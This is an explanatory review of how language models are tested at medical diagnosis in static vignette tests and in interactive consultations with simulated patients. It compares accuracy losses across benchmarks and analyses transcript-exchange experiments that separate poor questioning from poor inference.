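# Static and interactive tests of diagnosis by language models, and whether better questioning improves the diagnosis

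## What the two kinds of test ask a model to do

Diagnosis is the process of finding out which condition explains a patient's health problem, and also the conclusion reached. Clinicians usually start with a list of possible conditions, the differential diagnosis, and shorten it as findings come in. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it and form a working diagnosis, repeating these steps until they judge that they have explained the problem. The information comes from physical examination, tests, colleagues and history taking. In history taking, a clinician interviews the patient about the present complaint, past illnesses, medicines, family and way of life.

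Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the doctor's part in this cycle, and researchers test them at it in two ways. In a static evaluation, the model receives the whole case at once and names the diagnosis. In an interactive evaluation, it starts with little more than a complaint and must ask questions or order tests before naming the diagnosis. Models usually do worse in interactive evaluations, with an average drop of about 20% in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026). Both kinds can use the same cases and answer key, but they differ in what they require of the model as well as in difficulty, as a single case can show.

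### One patient, two tests

In an invented case, a 44-year-old man comes to an emergency department with two days of chest pain. The pain is sharp and gets worse when he breathes in, and he is short of breath on the stairs. He has no fever, cough or earlier illness. Eight days ago he took a thirteen-hour flight home from Singapore. His pulse is 108 beats a minute and his lungs sound clear. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. A blood test for heart damage and a chest X-ray are both normal. The reference diagnosis (the answer counted as correct) is pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs.

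Without its last sentence, that paragraph is a vignette. *Assessing Complex Emergency Management with Clinical Case-Vignettes* defines a vignette as a short, clear text about a realistic clinical situation, which lets different physicians assess the same scenario. In a static evaluation, the model reads the vignette and names the condition. It only has to do diagnostic inference, which means getting from a given set of findings to a diagnosis.

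StatPearls (2026), an online clinical reference, lists acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as the first condition to exclude in chest pain. It attributes roughly 31% of chest pain in emergency departments to this syndrome and 2% to pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. In this man, though, the normal ECG and blood test make a heart problem less likely, the clear X-ray makes a lung infection less likely, and the flight makes a clot the leading suspicion. Reyes and Abe, in *Deep Vein Thrombosis and Pulmonary Embolism*, a chapter of the US government's handbook of travel medicine, report that long flights may raise the risk of a clot two- to fourfold, mostly in the first week or two afterwards.

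The flight is the discriminating finding here because its presence or absence separates the diagnoses that the other findings have not ruled out. It could not settle the case without those findings. If a long flight makes embolism four times as likely and leaves the other causes of chest pain as common as before, it raises a 2% chance of embolism to only about 8%. The example is also simpler than most real cases. Most travellers who develop clots have some other risk factor, and a real department would order a CT scan of the lung arteries, the standard test for embolism. The invented file contains no scan, so the diagnosis has to rest on the history.

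In an interactive evaluation, the same model is told only that a 44-year-old man has had chest pain for two days. The other details stay in the case file. A program, usually also a language model, plays the patient and answers questions from the file, and a second program returns test results. For example, the model might ask what the pain feels like and learn that it is sharp and worse on breathing in. That suggests a lung problem, so the model asks about recent operations, time spent in bed and travel, and the simulated patient mentions Singapore. Two tests then rule out a heart problem, and the model diagnoses an embolism.

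Now suppose the model asks only about heart disease: whether the pain spreads to the arm, whether the man smokes, and whether his father had heart trouble. It orders the ECG and the blood test, finds both normal, and settles on a strained chest muscle. That diagnosis is reasonable given the man's replies, which were all true, but he didn't mention the flight because the model never asked about it. Clinicians call this premature closure, settling on a diagnosis before the findings justify it.

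*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) shows the same divergence in a case from a published report. Two dialogues start with the same complaint, a headache that has lasted three weeks. In one, the examining model asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and diagnoses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness if untreated. In the other, the model asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. A static test that listed the scalp, jaw and vision symptoms in its text might well have given both examiners the same score.

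### The consultation as a sequence of decisions

Interactive tests differ in their details but share a skeleton. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, set it out in notation for 1,000 simulated encounters, which they built from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has four parts:

$$c = (x_0, S, R, d^*)$$

Here $x_0$ is the opening complaint, $S$ is a script of what the patient could plausibly report, $R$ is a register of examination and test results, and $d^*$ is the reference diagnosis. The model sees only $x_0$. At each turn $t$ it takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reply $o_t$. The history $h_t$ is the record of everything exchanged so far, and it grows by one action and one reply per turn:

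$$h_t = (x_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_{t-1})$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model's way of choosing its next action from the history. The tilde means that the choice may involve chance. "History" here includes test results and the model's own questions as well as the medical history.

The model can take three actions. It can ask a question, which the simulated patient answers from $S$. It can order an examination or test, and it then receives the result if $R$ contains one or is told that the test is unavailable. If it ordered a CT scan for the man with chest pain, for example, it would have to continue without the result. It can also give a final diagnosis $\hat d$, which ends the encounter.

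A turn limit $T_{\max}$ keeps the model from ordering every test. Ravenda and colleagues allow 50 turns and then force the model to commit to a diagnosis with the information it has. *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) stops after 15 turns and counts an encounter without a diagnosis as a failure, so a model that asks good questions but needs more turns fares worse under its rule. After the encounter, *Hx2Dx* uses a model judge, a language model that compares $\hat d$ with $d^*$, to grade the diagnosis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. "A clot in the lung" should pass as correct for the man with chest pain. A partially correct answer gets the category or mechanism of the disease right but lacks the detail of the reference, and Ravenda and colleagues count it as a success in their main accuracy figures.

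*MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive test that doesn't need a judge. It keeps the multiple-choice options of the exam questions it is based on, so an answer key is enough to score it. The model first receives the question and the patient's age, sex and complaint, and at each turn it either asks for more information or picks an option.

The notation also gives the static test a precise form. The model receives $x_0$, $S$ and $R$ in a single prompt and answers at once:

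$$\hat d_{\text{static}} = \pi(x_0, S, R)$$

A model's full-information score is its accuracy on a set of cases when it is given everything the interactive test could reveal from the start. This is a closer comparison than a score on ordinary exam vignettes, because a vignette includes only the findings its writer chose to mention. The complete file is less selective and also contains the results of tests the model might never have ordered.

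Medical schools used this kind of interactive test long before language models existed. In the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), which Harden developed in the 1970s, candidates move through a series of stations. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, they have roughly 5 to 15 minutes at each, while an examiner marks a checklist or an overall rating. The patient is a standardised patient, an actor trained to present one illness the same way to every candidate. Ravenda and colleagues take from the OSCE the rule that the simulated patient answers only what the model asks. If the patient recited the whole script after one open question, the test would become static. A program playing the patient can depart from its role, which adds another source of error.

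### What the consultation adds to inference

In a consultation, the model still has to infer a diagnosis, but it also has other work to do, most obviously choosing what to ask. A vignette mentions the patient's flight whether or not the model is considering a clot, but in a consultation the model has to think of clots first to see why travel matters. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002), a review of psychological research on doctors, reports that in difficult cases clinicians form a few hypotheses early, work out what other findings each would predict, and look for those findings. A doctor who suspects an embolism, for example, would expect a recent period of immobility and so ask about travel. How useful a question is depends on how well its possible answers would distinguish between the candidate diagnoses, so it changes during the consultation.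 Asking whether the pain spreads to the arm is useful at the start, but much less so once two tests have found no heart problem.

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, distinguishes this skill from one that looks similar. Ling calls diagnosis from the complete case Fullsight and the step-by-step consultation Foresight, and adds a third condition, Hindsight, in which the model sees the complete case without its answer and picks out the most important facts. A model could be good at spotting the flight in a written case, which is a Hindsight task, but poor at thinking to ask about it while the reply is still unknown, which is a Foresight task.

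The model must also decide when to stop gathering information. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine treat this as an ongoing check on whether clinicians have collected enough to make a good decision about care, even if some doubt remains. Stopping too soon is called premature closure, while stopping too late wastes turns and, under a rule like that of *ClinDEF*, can make the model fail the whole case. Li and colleagues make the decision a separate step, in which the model judges its own confidence before each turn. They try several forms of that judgement, including a number between 0 and 1, a yes or no, and a rating on a five-point scale. A static test doesn't require this decision, because the text is fixed in advance.

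The two kinds of test also present the findings differently. *Note2Chat* (2026) contrasts history taking, a turn-by-turn dialogue, with the medical note that a clinician writes afterwards. A vignette resembles the note, because somebody has already put the events in order, turned lay words into medical ones and removed the chatter. In the dialogue, the man with chest pain may mention only that he got back from his sister's in Singapore last week, between a remark about his sleep and an answer about his diet, and the model has to infer that he took a thirteen-hour flight within the period of risk. It is also harder to tell which symptoms he doesn't have. The vignette states that he has no fever, but if fever never comes up in the dialogue, that may be only because the model did not ask.

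The order of the findings can matter too. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, implies that the same findings should lead to the same conclusion in any order. Elstein and Schwarz report that clinicians nevertheless give more weight to what they hear later. A model may also be affected by order when it reads a long transcript, which includes its own early guesses. Reading a dialogue is therefore hard to put under either heading. It is inference, because the findings are already there, but a static test does not test this skill.

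### Why static tests came first

Exam questions already existed in large numbers. MedQA, a widely used English collection, has more than 12,000, each with a patient record and a set of options. Chouayfati and colleagues point out that such questions are self-contained, so a reader with enough medical knowledge needs only the text to answer them. They are also easy to mark. In *Diagnosing virtual patients*, a study of medical students, Fink, Heitzmann and colleagues (2023) say that the correct final diagnosis is a popular measure in simulations for much the same reason, because a computer can score it fairly objectively.

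Testing human candidates in a consultation takes actors, rooms, specially written cases and checklists, resources that *Internal medicine residency training for unhealthy alcohol and other drug use* describes as substantial. Much of this became unnecessary once language models could play the patient. Interactive tests of models followed from about 2023, when the first version of CRAFT-MD appeared. In CRAFT-MD, models talk to simulated patients about skin complaints and other cases. A year later, Li and colleagues showed how to turn existing exam questions into consultations by splitting each record into an opening that the model sees and details that it has to ask for.

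Tang and colleagues object that static questions mostly measure recall, and that published questions can end up in models' training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. They therefore generate new cases from a database of diseases and symptoms. Interactive tests built from published cases can have the same problem, because the model may have seen those cases in training.

### Two questions about better questioning

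Suppose a developer improves the questioning of the model that missed the embolism, so that it now asks about travel. One may then want to know whether the final diagnosis in that consultation improves, with the model naming embolism instead of a strained muscle once it has the flight in the history. A separate question is whether the model now reasons better from any set of findings. If so, it would also do better on a finished vignette, about this man or another patient, where it asks no questions.

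Let $f$ stand for the model's inference from a finished history, so that its diagnosis is $\hat d = f(h_T)$, where $T$ is the last turn. Better questioning changes $h_T$, which can improve the diagnosis in the same consultation without any change in $f$, provided $f$ responds to the added finding. The model will do better on vignettes only if $f$ itself changes. An evaluator can study the single consultation by adding the flight to the history and seeing how the answer changes, but has to give the model a static test before and after the improvement in questioning to find out whether its general reasoning has improved. A rise in the interactive score doesn't show this, because it could come from better questions, better inference or both.

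Neither answer is obvious in advance. A model might learn of the flight and still attribute the symptoms to a muscle. Elstein and Schwarz make a similar point about clinicians, who can collect data thoroughly but misinterpret it, or collect too little but interpret it well. They call accuracy and thoroughness "analytically separable", but warn that expertise in problem solving can be separated from knowledge of the subject in analysis but not in practice. For example, someone who knows that clots can follow immobility has a reason to ask about travel and can interpret the reply.

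Fink and colleagues describe two possibilities for students. Activities such as gathering evidence may only be ways of applying knowledge, or they may contribute separately to a correct diagnosis. If the first is true of language models, a model that learns to ask better questions has probably also learnt some medicine, so its static score should rise too. If the second is true, its interactive score could rise while its static score stayed the same.

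## How far accuracy falls when the model has to ask

Researchers usually measure the drop by subtraction. For one model and one set of cases, they take the full-information score and subtract the interactive score:

$$G = A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{int}}$$

The difference $G$, in percentage points, is called the gathering loss. Subtraction can't establish that poor information gathering is the cause, although the name implies it. Many studies also use the original vignette instead of the complete case file that the definition requires, so their $A_{\text{full}}$ is an approximation.

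### The early demonstrations

The first large comparison came from CRAFT-MD, which Johri, Jeong and colleagues presented in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They gave four models 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. Each model read the vignette in one condition and interviewed a simulated patient in the other. With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% on the vignettes to 62.7% after the interviews, and GPT-3.5's fell from 65.7% to 46.7%. Accuracy also fell for two small open models, from 63.7% to 42.6% for Mistral-7B and from 39.5% to 31.9% for LLaMA-2-7B. When GPT-4 had to give a diagnosis in its own words, without options, it scored 48.6% on the vignettes and 26.4% after the interviews.

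In another test, the conversation ended after the patient's opening description, before the model could ask anything. GPT-4 still got 52.0% of the multiple-choice cases right, so asking questions raised its accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Asking questions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by only 3 points and lowered Mistral-7B's by 2.

Li and colleagues had found the same reversal in *MEDIQ* in 2024. On MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 55.8% with the complete record and 45.6% with only the patient's age, sex and complaint. Letting it ask questions from that starting point lowered its score to 42.2%. Averaged over the models they tested, the option to ask cut accuracy by 11.3% relative to answering at once, even though the models asked nothing in most cases. The best version of their system, which gave reasons for its confidence ratings and averaged several of them, raised GPT-3.5's score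 to 50.2%. This was higher than its score without asking, but lower than its score with the complete record.

Later studies have repeatedly confirmed that models are less accurate when they have to ask for information than when they are given all of it, including with newer models and without answer options. There is much less evidence for the stranger result, that asking questions can make a model less accurate than answering from the initial information alone, and Li and colleagues' own improved system eliminated this effect for their larger models.

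### Later comparisons on matched cases

Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test called ROUNDS-Bench from 468 cases, divided equally among six areas of medicine. Fifteen models diagnosed each case both from the complete record and in an interactive version that starts with the patient's basic details and main complaint. The simulated patient then releases a part of the record only when the model asks for it specifically, so a request like "tell me everything" gets no information.

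Zhan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 12.75% and the quality of supporting evidence by 24.36%. The first figure is in percentage points, because the gaps they list for the fifteen models average 12.76 points. With full information, the models scored about 48% on average, so the relative loss in accuracy is roughly 27%.

The second figure, 24.36%, is probably in percentage points too. It is the fall in the share of cases where the model supported its diagnosis with all the key findings, including the negative ones. That share averaged about 37% in the interactive test, so a relative loss of 24.36% would be only about 12 points. That is no more than the loss in accuracy, but Zhan and colleagues found that evidence quality fell further than accuracy for most models. Some correct diagnoses in the interactive test must therefore have rested on incomplete evidence. They also found that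 many of the lost cases went from correct to wrong rather than to "partially correct", so the models did not become more cautious when they had less information.

The losses are larger in *MedRoundsQA*, by Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026). They turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into records with 24 fields, which doctors then corrected by hand. A model either received the record directly or interviewed a simulated patient who answered from it, for up to 20 turns, and had to name the diagnosis without a list of options. Fifteen models lost between 13 and 39 percentage points when they had to interview the patient. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored highest in both conditions but fell from 72.0% to 41.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 65.8% to 26.7%. Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 difficult cases and averaged 48%, while five of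 the models averaged 27%, so a doctor could get considerably more out of these conversations than the models did.

For *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges* (2025), Sangwon, Zhang and Steele converted 815 cases from a *JAMA* series into conversations. One program played the patient and another supplied examination and test results. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 79.8% on the vignettes and 69.1% in conversation when it had multiple-choice options in both, a loss of 10.7 points. When it had to answer in conversation without options, its score fell another 37.4 points to 31.7%, so most of the total drop came from removing the options.

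The table gives one model from each study, usually the one with the highest static score. Its last row has no single model's scores.

| Study | Cases | Answer | Model | Static to interactive | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johri and colleagues | 2,000, mostly exam | options | GPT-4 | 82.0% to 62.7% | 19.3 | 24% |
| Johri and colleagues | same | free | GPT-4 | 48.6% to 26.4% | 22.2 | 46% |
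| Li and colleagues | MedQA exam | options | GPT-3.5 | 55.8% to 42.2% | 13.6 | 24% |
| Sangwon and colleagues | 815 from *JAMA* | options | o1 | 79.8% to 69.1% | 10.7 | 13% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 468, mixed | free | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.2% to 49.4% | 15.8 | 24% |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 1,387, exam and journal | free | Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% to 41.9% | 30.1 | 42% |
| Ravenda and colleagues | 1,000 from a journal | free | all tested | every model lower | – | – |

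The table omits one well-known drop because it measures something other than the accuracy lost when a model has to gather information. *MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows a model through history taking, diagnosis, a treatment plan and the patient's later questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.76 on static diagnosis and 0.52 on the full workflow, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 goes from 0.70 to 0.43. But the workflow score has stricter requirements, so a model can name the right disease and still fail because it skipped core evidence or proposed an unsafe drug. Requirements on the consultation process alone bring Gemini 3 Pro down to 0.64, and the rest of the workflow accounts for the other 12 points. The full drop is useful to know about a system that will prescribe.

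### Points, proportions and floors

When GPT-5 had to collect the findings on rare diseases itself, its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 37.0%. That is a loss of 38 percentage points, or 51% of its static score. Both numbers are correct, and either can appear in a summary as "accuracy fell by" so many per cent. The relative loss is the gathering loss divided by the starting score:

$$L = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{int}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

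The 12.75% reported by Zhan and colleagues and the 11.3% reported by Li and colleagues, for example, aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average in percentage points and the second is a relative loss. They also have different baselines, since the 11.3% compares asking with not asking. For GPT-3.5, that comparison gives a relative loss of 7.4%, which is only 3.4 points.

Measuring the drop in points can also mislead when models differ in strength, because a model with a low static score has less to lose. This is called a floor effect. In *MedRoundsQA*, Microsoft's small model Phi-4 lost 13.4 points, the least of the fifteen models, while Kimi K2.5 lost 30.1. But Phi-4 started at only 33.2%, and both models lost about two-fifths of their static scores, so the smaller drop doesn't show that Phi-4 copes better with consultations. The floor effect is clearer still in CRAFT-MD's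 free-response results, where Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B started at 22.2% and 16.9% and both finished at 6.6%.

With four answer options, guessing alone earns about 25%, so the floor is higher. One can correct for this by counting only the part of the static score that lies above guessing:

$$L_{\text{guess}} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{int}}}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.25}$$

In CRAFT-MD's multiple-choice test, LLaMA-2-7B lost 7.6 points of accuracy and GPT-4 lost 19.3. But LLaMA-2-7B started only 14.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, so it lost 52% of its margin over chance, while GPT-4 lost 34%. The 25% baseline may itself be too low for exam questions, since GPT-3.5 scored 36.7% when Li and colleagues gave it the question and its options with no patient information.

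Comparing models by relative loss can also be misleading. The few cases that a weak model solves are likely to be easy ones, where a routine interview turns up enough to make the diagnosis. Two models that both lose 40% may therefore have lost quite different kinds of case. Reporting the static and interactive scores along with the gap is safest.

### Why the sizes don't transfer between studies

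Besides affecting the floor, a list of answer options helps the model choose which diseases to ask about during a consultation and eliminate wrong answers at the end. Mohamed and colleagues found that removing the options from static cases lowered models' accuracy by 10 to 26 points. When a multiple-choice static score is compared with a free-response interactive score, as with o1's 79.8% and 31.7%, the difference includes both the effect of removing the options and the loss from having to gather information.

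Even when the static and interactive tests use the same answer format, the format's effect on the accuracy gap is hard to predict. Removing the answer options from both conditions of CRAFT-MD widened GPT-4's drop in accuracy slightly, from 19.3 to 22.2 points, but narrowed Mistral-7B's from 21.1 to 15.6, probably because Mistral-7B scored so low without the options that its accuracy had less room to fall.

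The information the model can obtain during the encounter may matter more. In *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 218 text questions from a neurosurgery question bank. In free response, it scored 78.4% on the vignettes and 30.3% when it could talk only to a simulated patient. They then added a program that returned examination and test results on request, and changed the instructions to tell the model to use it. The score rose to 61.8%, which narrowed the gap with the vignettes from 48 points to 17. In the patient-only version, GPT-4o asked for examination or test findings in under a third of cases, although 73% of the cases contained some.

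A turn limit can have an effect of similar size. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) normally allows 20 exchanges, and GPT-4 then diagnoses 52% of the exam-based cases correctly. With 10 exchanges it diagnoses 25%, a drop of 27 points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table. However, raising the limit to 30 lowered accuracy slightly, and in *MedRoundsQA* accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns. A limit therefore distorts the score mainly when it allows too few turns for the particular test.

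Studies also differ in how hard their cases are. In ROUNDS-Bench, most models got more than half of the exam-style cases right interactively, but average accuracy on published case reports was below 35%. With a 12-turn limit, Kimi K2.5 diagnosed 54% of the easy cases in *MedRoundsQA* and 18% of the hard ones. Static scores also fall on hard cases, so these interactive scores alone don't show how difficulty affects the gap between static and interactive accuracy. A rare disease could plausibly widen the gap, because a vignette includes the finding that distinguishes the disease, while a routine interview may never reach it. It could also narrow the gap if the model fails to recognise the disease even when given all the findings.

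### A study with almost no gap

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) found little drop in accuracy in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. They tested six models on 1,273 MedQA cases, first as ordinary questions and then as three-round consultations. Each model's two scores differed by no more than 6 points. GPT-4o answered 82.3% of the cases correctly after talking to the patient.

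Accuracy falls little in this test because the simulated patient opens with a detailed account that includes medical history, symptoms and diagnostic findings, so the model has most of the vignette before it asks its first question. The model also chooses its final answer from four options. Zuo and colleagues conclude that dialogue in itself does little harm when the patient is unbiased. Their results support that conclusion for patients who volunteer this much information, but provide little evidence about how a model would do with a patient who mentions only chest pain.

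No model in the main results of Johri, Zhan or Mohamed and their colleagues shows a true reversal, in which a model does better by asking questions than when given all the information. The reversals in CRAFT-MD and MEDIQ are of another kind, in which a model that asks questions does worse than one that answers straight from the opening complaint.

### Whether the rankings hold

If every model lost the same amount of accuracy, the static test would still rank them correctly, and the gap would hardly matter for choosing between them. In ROUNDS-Bench, the static and interactive rankings are nearly the same. The four models with the highest static scores keep their places in the interactive test, and the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

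Further down the list, the static score can be a poor guide to interactive accuracy. Three models tie at 53.4% with full information but score 44.9%, 39.5% and 33.9% in the interactive test. The lowest of these is a distilled reasoning model, trained to imitate the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. It scores 4 points higher than an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size with full information, but 5 points lower in the interactive test. For the 14-billion-parameter versions, the distilled model's lead of 4.5 points becomes a deficit of nearly 11.

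The *JAMA* cases support the same conclusion. A distilled DeepSeek model and the Llama model of the same size score 69.0% and 70.9% on the multiple-choice vignettes, but their scores are almost 16 points apart after a conversation. Zhan and colleagues suggest that imitating worked solutions teaches a model to reason about the facts it is given, but not what to ask for. The scores are consistent with that explanation, but also with the distilled model handling long dialogues badly.

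Model rankings are less stable in *MedRoundsQA*. The rank correlation between static and interactive scores is about 0.75 across all fifteen models, but much of that comes from weak models doing poorly at both tasks. Among the nine models that score above 60% on the full record, the correlation is zero. MiniMax M2.5 rises from last of the nine on the full record to second in the consultations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from sixth to last. Some of this reordering is noise, since the nine static scores lie within 12 points of one another and each has a margin of error of about 2 points. But MiniMax M2.5 trails Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3 points on the static test and beats it by nearly 12 on the interactive one.

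Schmidgall and colleagues likewise found that MedQA scores only weakly predicted scores in *AgentClinic*. Part of the mismatch may come from the answer format, since MedQA is multiple-choice and *AgentClinic* requires an open-ended diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* uses the same records and open-ended answers in both its static and interactive tests, so it is better evidence that a static test can separate strong models from weak ones and still fail to identify the best diagnostician among the strong models.

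## Whether the loss comes from asking or from inferring

A model can fail an interactive case because it doesn't obtain the findings it needs, or because it obtains them but draws the wrong conclusion. Both failures count equally toward the gathering loss, so researchers have tried to separate them by having one model ask the questions and another make the diagnosis.

### Exchanging transcripts

The experiment is called a transcript exchange, and it has four steps:

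1. Every model takes the ordinary interactive test, which produces a score for each model and a transcript for each case.
2. The experimenter chooses one model's transcripts and removes its final diagnoses.
3. A second model receives these transcripts in place of its own interviews. It can't ask anything more and has to name a diagnosis.
4. The same judge grades the answers, and the experimenter compares the result with the score the second model earned from its own questions.

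Let $A_{i \to j}$ be the accuracy when model $i$ asks and model $j$ diagnoses. The ordinary interactive score of model $j$ is then $A_{j \to j}$. Changing $i$ while keeping $j$ fixed shows how much the interview matters, and changing $j$ while keeping $i$ fixed shows how well different models use the same interview. The share of its loss that model $j$ recovers when it gets model $i$'s transcripts is

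$$\rho_{i \to j} = \frac{A_{i \to j} - A_{j \to j}}{A_{\text{full},j} - A_{j \to j}}$$

Ravenda and colleagues ran this experiment on the 1,000 cases of *Hx2Dx*. The case reports date from 1992 to 2026, and none involve patients who could not speak. Seven models took both the interactive test and the matched static test, which supplied the complete file, including images. Partially correct diagnoses again count as successes.

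GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored highest in the interactive test, so Ravenda and colleagues gave its transcripts to the other six models. They rebuilt each consultation as the sequence of messages GLM had seen, and presented GLM's questions and test orders as the new model's own messages. The new model saw the patient's answers, the test results, the images and GLM's written descriptions of the images, but not GLM's private reasoning. It then had to commit to a diagnosis.

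| Model | Static | Interactive | With GLM's transcripts | Points lost | Points recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% | 36.5 | 8.9 | 24% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – | 25.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% | 24.8 | 3.8 | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% | 36.2 | 13.7 | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% | 34.3 | 24.4 | 71% |
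| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% | 34.2 | 24.0 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% | 29.4 | 19.2 | 65% |

All six models did better with GLM's transcripts than with their own. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy and recovered 24.4 of the 34.3 points it had lost. GPT-6 Luna, from OpenAI, recovered only 8.9 of its 36.5 lost points.

Luna leads the static test but comes third in the interactive test, where it has to ask the questions. Given the transcripts of GLM's interviews, Luna scores 56.3%, slightly above GLM's own 54.4%, though the difference is within the range of chance. Luna can therefore use these interviews about as well as GLM can, so its seven-point deficit in the interactive test must come mainly from the interviews it conducts.

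### Two claims about the bottleneck

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that poor information gathering is the main limitation of current models. This conclusion combines the claim that differences in questioning explain why some models do worse than others in the interactive test with the claim that poor questioning explains why every model does worse there than in the static test.

The exchange is good evidence for the claim about differences between models. Most of the gap between the best and worst models disappears when they share an interview. It falls from 32.5 points when each model asks its own questions to 11.4 points when they all work from GLM's transcripts.

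The evidence about the loss from the static score is weaker. In total, the six models in the table lost 195.4 points and recovered 94.0, or 48%. The rest is still unexplained, including 27.6 points for Luna.

A low share recovered doesn't prove that a model reasons badly, either. GLM's interviews are better than the other models', but GLM itself still lost 25.3 points with them. DeepSeek recovered only 15% of its loss because its own interviews were already nearly as useful as GLM's. A better interviewer than GLM might have recovered much more for both DeepSeek and Luna. The share recovered compares two interviewers, so it would measure the full loss from poor questioning only if one of them asked everything that mattered.

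Ravenda and colleagues also use consultation length as evidence. Consultations ending in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than successful ones, and for most models they were slightly longer. Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet Luna was almost 22 points more accurate. This makes it unlikely that the models fail simply because they stop too early. It is weaker evidence about the quality of their questions, because a hard case can both lengthen a consultation and make the diagnosis harder to infer.

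Accuracy also varied by field of medicine. Averaged over the models, it was lowest in lung disease, at 26.9%, and above 50% in psychiatry and endocrinology. Ravenda and colleagues suggest that lung cases are hard because the key evidence often lies in scans, breathing tests or past exposures, which are far removed from the opening complaint. That is plausible, but these scores come only from interactive tests, and lung cases might be just as hard for a model that has the complete file.

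### What a transcript carries besides findings

For the exchange to isolate questioning, the transcript should pass on findings and nothing else. GLM's transcripts also passed on some of its inference.

The written descriptions of images are the clearest example. If GLM wrote that a chest scan showed a clot, a model with poor vision no longer had to find the clot itself, whereas in the static test it had to read the scan unaided. Part of the smaller models' gain may therefore come from help with reading images rather than from asking better questions.

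The questions can also reveal the suspected diagnosis. Suppose GLM had asked the man with chest pain about long flights, swelling in one leg and clots in the family. Even if he had answered no to all three, the questions would still show the new model that a clot was under consideration. An order for an unusual antibody test reveals even more. The effect could be stronger in this experiment because the questions appear as the new model's own earlier messages, as if it had already formed the suspicion.

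Hints of this kind could also explain why the models' scores are closer together with GLM's transcripts. The best and worst models are 28.8 points apart on the complete files but only 11.4 points apart with the transcripts, and their scores are then close to GLM's own accuracy. The transcripts may lack findings that the stronger models could have used, or they may steer every model towards GLM's answer. Comparing the wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations. If the other models repeat GLM's particular mistakes more often than they would by chance on such cases, the transcripts are probably steering them.

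The scoring rule also affects the result, because it counts partially correct answers as successes. When the models conducted their own consultations, partially correct answers made up between 67% and 76% of successes for the three smallest models, and about a third for GLM. If only fully correct diagnoses count, Llama 4 Scout's interactive score falls from 23.6% to 7.7%, and GLM's from 54.4% to 36.6%. A transcript that leads a small model to the right group of diseases gets the same credit as one that leads it to the exact disease, so the 71% recovery may overstate the recovery in exact diagnoses.

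GLM's imperfect interviews make poor questioning look less harmful than it is, while its image descriptions and hints make poor questioning look more harmful. The 24% and 71% are therefore neither lower nor upper limits on the share of the loss that comes from asking.

### Crossing interviewers with diagnosticians

*Hx2Dx* only passes transcripts from the best interviewer to the others. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, had already paired each of several interviewers with each of several diagnosticians. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each questioned the same simulated patients for one to five rounds. These three models and OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview then made diagnoses from every set of interviews.

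After five rounds, o1-preview diagnosed 43.9% of cases correctly with Claude's interviews, 48.1% with GPT-4o's and 50.0% with GPT-4o-mini's. Claude's interviews gave comparatively poor results whichever model made the diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini was the weakest diagnostician of the five models, but its interviews were at least as useful to o1-preview as any other model's, so skill at asking and skill at diagnosing evidently don't have to go together.

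Liu and colleagues attribute Claude's weakness to the kinds of question it asked. It spent more of its turns on details of symptoms the patient had already mentioned, which left fewer for other symptoms and for family or medical history. That is a serious drawback when an interview has at most five rounds, but comparing three interviewers can't show that it caused the lower accuracy.

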